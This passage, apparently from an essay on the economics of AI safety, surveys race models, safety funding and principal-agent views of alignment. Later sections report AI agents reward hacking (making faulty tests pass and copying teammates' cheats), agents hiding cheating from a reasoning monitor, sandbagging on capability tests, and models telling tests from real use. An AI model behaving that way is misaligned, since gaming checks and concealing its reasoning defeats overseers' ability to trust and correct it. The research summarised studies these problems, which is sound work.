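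The value of a statistical life has a similar limitation, since Jones has to treat extinction as exactly as bad as everyone dying separately. Chevalier tests whether governments act as if this were true by looking at spending on asteroid defence, since asteroids also threaten whole populations. Chevalier guesses that American planetary defence has halved the chance that an asteroid destroys the country, a reduction of about 12 in a million over ten years, and generously puts its total cost at $3 billion. That is 4,000 lives saved on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

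The asteroid figure depends on Chevalier's guess that the risk has halved, and it reflects what governments do rather than what they should do. Still, it is discouraging for anyone who hopes governments will pay for AI safety on Jones's scale. Asteroid defence is popular, the probabilities are well understood, and the technology works. AI safety lacks the last two advantages, and Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the President were cutting spending on AI risk while maintaining planetary defence.

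### How a race changes spending on safety

Companies could pay for safety themselves, but they bear little of the harm from an accident, and spending on safety leaves them less to spend on winning a race. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each lab reasons that the others will go ahead regardless, and that it may be more careful than they are.

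How much a developer gives up depends on the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. They assume that

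$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = \frac{A\,X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

In this model, p is performance, s is now the odds of avoiding a disaster, and X_p and X_s are the computing power used for each. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

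Suppose computing power gets cheaper and a developer doubles its use for both purposes. The odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16 percent, because the system's extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Between identical developers, dearer computing power therefore makes the race safer only if

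$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Subsidies can backfire for the same reason. A modest subsidy to one developer may buy more performance than safety, and it also pressures its rivals to cut corners. An enormous subsidy works better because once the rivals have no realistic chance of winning, the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and put its cheap computing power into safety. This assumes that the developer cares only about winning a prize of fixed size. If a more capable system is worth more, the developer has a reason to keep improving performance even without rivals. Such a large subsidy would also require the government to create a near-monopoly in a very powerful technology, which is dangerous too.

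Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful developer often reduces safety when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its competitors. The less careful developer responds to the stronger competition by taking more risks, and the careful one may be unable to offset this. Subsidising the careful developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and no one but the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

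Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The larger problem for policymakers is that nobody has good estimates of θ, α or β for advanced AI. The model is most useful as a warning that the same policy can raise or lower the risk, depending on those values.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

A large enough disaster might be expected to deter even a selfish developer, since it would die too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that it would not. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the AI is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The player who deploys first expects

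$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the one who comes second expects

$$-(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion, deployment costs $1 trillion, the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $50 trillion. Going first has an expected value of minus $3 trillion, and coming second has an expected value of minus $10 trillion. Each player therefore prefers to go first, even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe would cost each player $500 trillion instead, the values become minus $93 trillion and minus $100 trillion, and going first is still better by $7 trillion.

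The probability of a catastrophe matters because a developer whose AI fails gets no prize. But in this example, that probability would have to exceed 90 percent before either player held back.

The incentive to race is stronger if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival, as in Jones's account of the labs. A player that puts its rival's chance of success at 70 percent gains $12 trillion by going first if a catastrophe costs $50 trillion, and $57 trillion if it costs $500 trillion, so the players who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race.

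All of this assumes that a player who waits will see its rival deploy anyway, at the same level of risk. If both could hold back, each would get zero, which is better than minus $3 trillion, and a player that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can still choose whether to race, reaches this more hopeful result. In that model, cooperation is stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The prospect of a large catastrophe therefore deters players only if they can expect each other to hold back. This is why a government would benefit from being able to check what its rivals are doing, although Tan warns that a player who sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

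### Where customers reward safety

Many AI failures are more ordinary, and companies do lose money from them. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations may lose bookings or have to pay compensation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several such firms that buy access to the same provider's AI model. Both the firms and the provider can pay for extra safety training, which reduces accidents.

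Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. With five firms whose services are moderately similar, the formulas imply that a cut in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. But competition also reduces profits, and each firm tends to invest less in safety as the number of competitors grows.

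The provider is more likely to invest too little. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it has to bargain over fees and recovers only part of that benefit. This gap is more worrying than it would be for any single firm because one provider's model may serve thousands of businesses.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, so the result doesn't contradict Tan's. Customers can punish frequent failures that they can trace to a company. They can't learn from experience which lab is most likely to cause human extinction, and they couldn't punish the lab afterward. Good commercial safety records are therefore weak evidence that market pressure also controls the worst risks.

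### Standards, liability and a tax on chips

Minimum standards address the race because a developer loses less by being careful if its rivals have to be careful too. In Tsoy's model, a standard stricter than what the market already provides raises safety, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. A regulator may want that outcome if the risk is catastrophic. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and enforcement requires a way to measure safety. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities. It also reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such measures remain voluntary.

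Ordinary liability can't deter extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post a bond in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that making developers as cautious as a social planner would take a bond of twice the catastrophe's cost to each player, or $100 trillion in the example above. But that calculation assumes developers lose the bond only if the AI proves unsafe. Under Tan's scheme, they would lose it whenever they deployed without a certificate, so $20 trillion would be enough, though that is still far more than any company has. Smaller bonds would deter some reckless deployment, especially where the likely harm is survivable. Developers could instead agree to share the prize, but in the same example the loser would need about 48 percent of it, and a winner with overwhelming power might not keep the agreement.

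Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, and use the revenue for safety research. The tax and the research are best judged separately. Jensen and colleagues calculate that a GPU tax alone makes a race between similar developers safer only if the safety tax is high enough, because the GPU tax also raises the price of the computing power that developers use for safety. Exempting safety work would help, but the same chips can do other work, which developers could relabel as safety work. The revenue could be substantial. Raising $100 billion in 2025 would have required taking about a third of that year's AI investment, and the rate needed falls as investment grows.

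When countries compete, alignment research has an advantage over restrictions on AI development, because if the research works, other countries can use it to make their own AI safer. Chevalier worries that they would free-ride on American research. That is unfair to whoever pays for it, but Chevalier also worries that if the United States restricted AI development instead, other countries might take more risks to gain an edge.

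## Whether alignment is a principal-agent problem

Economists may be able to help with alignment research itself, as well as with deciding how much to spend on it. That depends on how much of their knowledge of principals and agents still applies when the agent is a machine.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that nobody can write a complete reward function either. A reward function is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. For example, OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

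Designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts. They can't foresee everything, adding detail takes effort, and some of what they care about is too hard to specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

People cope with incomplete contracts because law, reputation and conscience also constrain them. Suppose a firm pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't cover this, but she walks around the vase. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel bad. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gains nothing by avoiding the vase. Penalising it for every change to the room would not solve this, because it should knock the vase over if the boxes hold equipment for trauma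 patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count that against those actions.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Even a designer who knows what the reward leaves out may be unable to measure it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that tying pay closely to a measurable task can backfire by drawing effort away from unmeasured tasks. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test practice and less teaching of creative problem-solving.

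Suppose a coding agent has ten hours of computing time and earns a reward for each test its code passes. It passes eight tests an hour for the first five hours, and two an hour after that, when only the hard ones remain. It could instead spend up to five hours looking for faults that no test covers, and would fix one an hour. Training has also made it place some weight on sound code, equivalent to $10 of reward for each fault it fixes.

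At $4 a test, the hard tests bring in $8 an hour, so the agent looks for faults instead. It passes 40 tests and fixes five faults. At $6 a test, the hard tests bring in $12 an hour, so it passes 50 tests and fixes no faults. If a passed test is worth $20 to the owner and a fixed fault is worth $100, the higher reward gains the owner $200 from extra passed tests but loses $500 from unfixed faults. The owner does better with the weaker incentive, even though the agent passes fewer tests.

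*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system pursues an incomplete goal without limit. In one example, the designers of a content feed value the sum of four scores, which measure advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100.

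Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. If it raises the two evenly, the total climbs to 20 by the time all four scores are 5. The system keeps going until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designers end up worse off than when they started, although the system seemed to be working for a while.

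The damage in this example is limited because the scores stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. At least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, when the attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, and each attribute's value relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

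They also assume that the goal never changes. If people can revise it regularly, each time naming the attributes they currently care about most, the system can keep making them better off. This works only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from revising the goal. Businesses deal with incomplete contracts in a similar way, by planning to renegotiate.

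### Can market prices restrain an AI?

Employers do not rely only on contracts, because wasted resources also cost a firm money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether this cost could restrain a misaligned AI. In Pinter's model, each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent splits it between useful work, which the firm combines with labour to produce output, and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent puts some weight on the firm's profit and some on its score in the unauthorised task, and the owner cannot control the split. If the agent diverts anything, it does so up to the point where

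$$m\,\Pi'(a) = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

The capacity devoted to useful work is a, and the capacity the agent diverts is b. On the left, Π′(a) is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for disasters. The right side is what one more unit of diverted capacity adds to the score. It rises with ψ, the weight on the score, and falls as b grows, at a rate that depends on b₀.

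Diversion partly corrects itself, because useful computing becomes scarcer and more valuable as agents divert more. Labour also produces less when there is less useful computing, so firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and an extra unit of useful computing becomes more profitable. In Pinter's numerical example, diverting half of all capacity raises the marginal profit from useful computing by 74 percent. It would rise by 59 percent even if wages did not change, so most of the restraint on diversion comes from scarcity within the firm rather than from the labour market effect that Pinter emphasises.

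The restraint weakens if diversion endangers everyone. Pinter assumes that greater total diversion makes a common loss more likely, for instance because one firm's agents disrupt systems that others share. Such a loss destroys part of the economy's output, but the agent keeps its score because it has already passed the test. When other agents divert more, each firm can expect to keep less profit, so an agent gives up less by diverting too. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced profits and scores by the same proportion.

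As a result, expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the numerical example, a common loss destroys 99 percent of output, and there are three equilibria:

| Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Share of profit people expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

If agents expect little diversion, useful work is rewarding and they divert little. If they expect a lot, there is hardly any profit left to protect, so they divert almost everything. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small error in expectations grows and pushes the economy toward one of the other two.

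Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and asked four language models, three times each, for more plausible ones. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates implies a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity. This is weak evidence, since the low diversion comes mostly from the language models' guesses.

Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, but more checking by every firm does not necessarily help, because it increases useful output, which raises wages and makes further useful work less profitable. But moving a little spending from computing capacity to checking raises welfare in the model, because it reduces diversion without lowering output.

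All of this requires the agent to put some weight on profit. Market prices would not restrain a system that gave no weight to the firm's income.

### Objections to the analogy

Economists usually ask how to motivate an agent whose goals differ from the principal's, while AI developers ask how to give the agent the right goals. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the second question more fundamental because a developer shapes an AI system's goals through training, whereas an employer mostly has to take an employee's goals as given. If training reliably produced the right goals, incentives would be unnecessary.

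Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that training optimizes a system for the reward as the designer wrote it. Wherever that differs from what the designer meant, the system and the designer are in conflict, much like an employee and an employer. Korinek and Balwit also see a deeper equivalence, since parents and military leaders try to change people's goals as well as their incentives, and programmers often have to work around systems they cannot fully change. These replies show that the problem is similar, but not that the same solution is best. When a developer can easily correct a system's aims, doing so will usually be better than rewarding the system for acting against them.

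Another objection is that an AI system may not value pay or fear dismissal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that fines and lost business are hard to apply to AI systems. They suggest building in something like guilt instead, so that the system counts a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, go further and argue that AI rewards have advantages over money. These rewards include training scores and permission to use a computer. A designer can raise a score without cost or limit, and so can offer incentives that no employer could afford. Their argument doesn't require the system to want anything in a human sense, only that its choices are consistent, so that an economist can describe them as if the system were maximising something. Systems whose behaviour changes with the wording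 of a prompt may not meet this condition. Restricting permissions is more robust, because a system without access to email cannot send it, whatever its preferences.

The most serious objection is that people may be unable to check an agent much more capable than they are. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* describes an information gap that grows until the principal gets nothing from the relationship. It also points to a gap in existing theory. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when a principal doesn't know what an agent can do, the best contract is linear, meaning that pay rises in a straight line with output. But his result assumes that nothing the agent does can severely harm the principal, which nobody can assume about a very powerful AI.

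Bergemann and colleagues offer a partial answer with a model in which a designer uses tests to decide how much freedom to give each AI system. Systems can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but they cannot pass one that is beyond their ability. If more capable systems are also better aligned, testing lets the designer do as well as if it knew each system's abilities and aims. If more capable systems are worse aligned, which is the case that worries people most, testing is useless in the model, and the designer can do no better than give every system the same limited permissions.

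They also show that a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one perfectly, even if the weaker one is biased too. The designer lets the weaker AI choose the stronger one's rewards from a carefully built menu. The proof assumes the weaker AI can observe how the stronger one is misaligned, for instance by reading its written reasoning.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

An AI agent's written reasoning can stop revealing what the agent is doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read AI agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained the agents heavily on it, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

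Vaid's own 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, suggest that checking finished work isn't enough either. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told agents not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

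When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

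Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30 percent when they stayed silent.

In standard incentive theory, a principal discourages bad work by refusing to reward it. In these experiments, a rejected cheating solution still showed other agents how to pass a test that every honest solution failed. An incentive scheme for teams of AI agents must therefore control what the agents see as well as what it rewards. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. Deleting rejected cheating solutions from the record might also help, but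 Vaid has not tested this.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. They also varied labels more than rewards, so they show little about how an agent would respond to a penalty imposed on the agent itself.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This somewhat supports the view that training matters more than incentives. But in another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

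### Who is the principal?

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer wants a fair system for screening job applicants and removes race from the data. The system infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so it is not directly aligned. In another, the owner of a social network learns that a system that maximises engagement is increasing political polarisation but keeps using it, so the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

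Better engineering could solve the first problem but not the second, because there the operator already has what he wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore think social alignment requires laws and social norms, some of which apply directly to AI systems.

Someone also has to work out what society wants. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, when there are three or more options, the only methods of combining people's rankings that meet three reasonable conditions are dictatorships, which follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else thinks. The conditions are that the method produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two.

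Majority voting fails on consistency, as the earlier cycle over medical questions shows. Giving points for each place avoids cycles but breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose five people rank three ways an AI assistant could respond, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank full answers first, answers with warnings second and refusal third. The other two rank warnings first, refusal second and full answers third. Warnings win by seven points to six. If those two people now move refusal to last place, full answers win by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about full answers versus warnings. Full answers would also win if refusal were not on the list, so a developer could change the result by choosing which options to offer.

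Each way around the theorem has a drawback. Majority voting works if the options run from permissive to strict and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, but people's preferences may not fit this pattern. A social planner can add up how strongly people feel about the options instead of using only their rankings, but must then decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

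Korinek and Balwit accept that ideal social alignment is unattainable and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the rest open. For example, it might rank refusing to help anyone build a pathogen above helping, but leave open how an AI system should answer medical questions.

Social norms could fill some of the gaps, since they are rules a community has already worked out. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that norms vary widely between communities, and a developer whose system serves many of them still has to choose whose norms apply.
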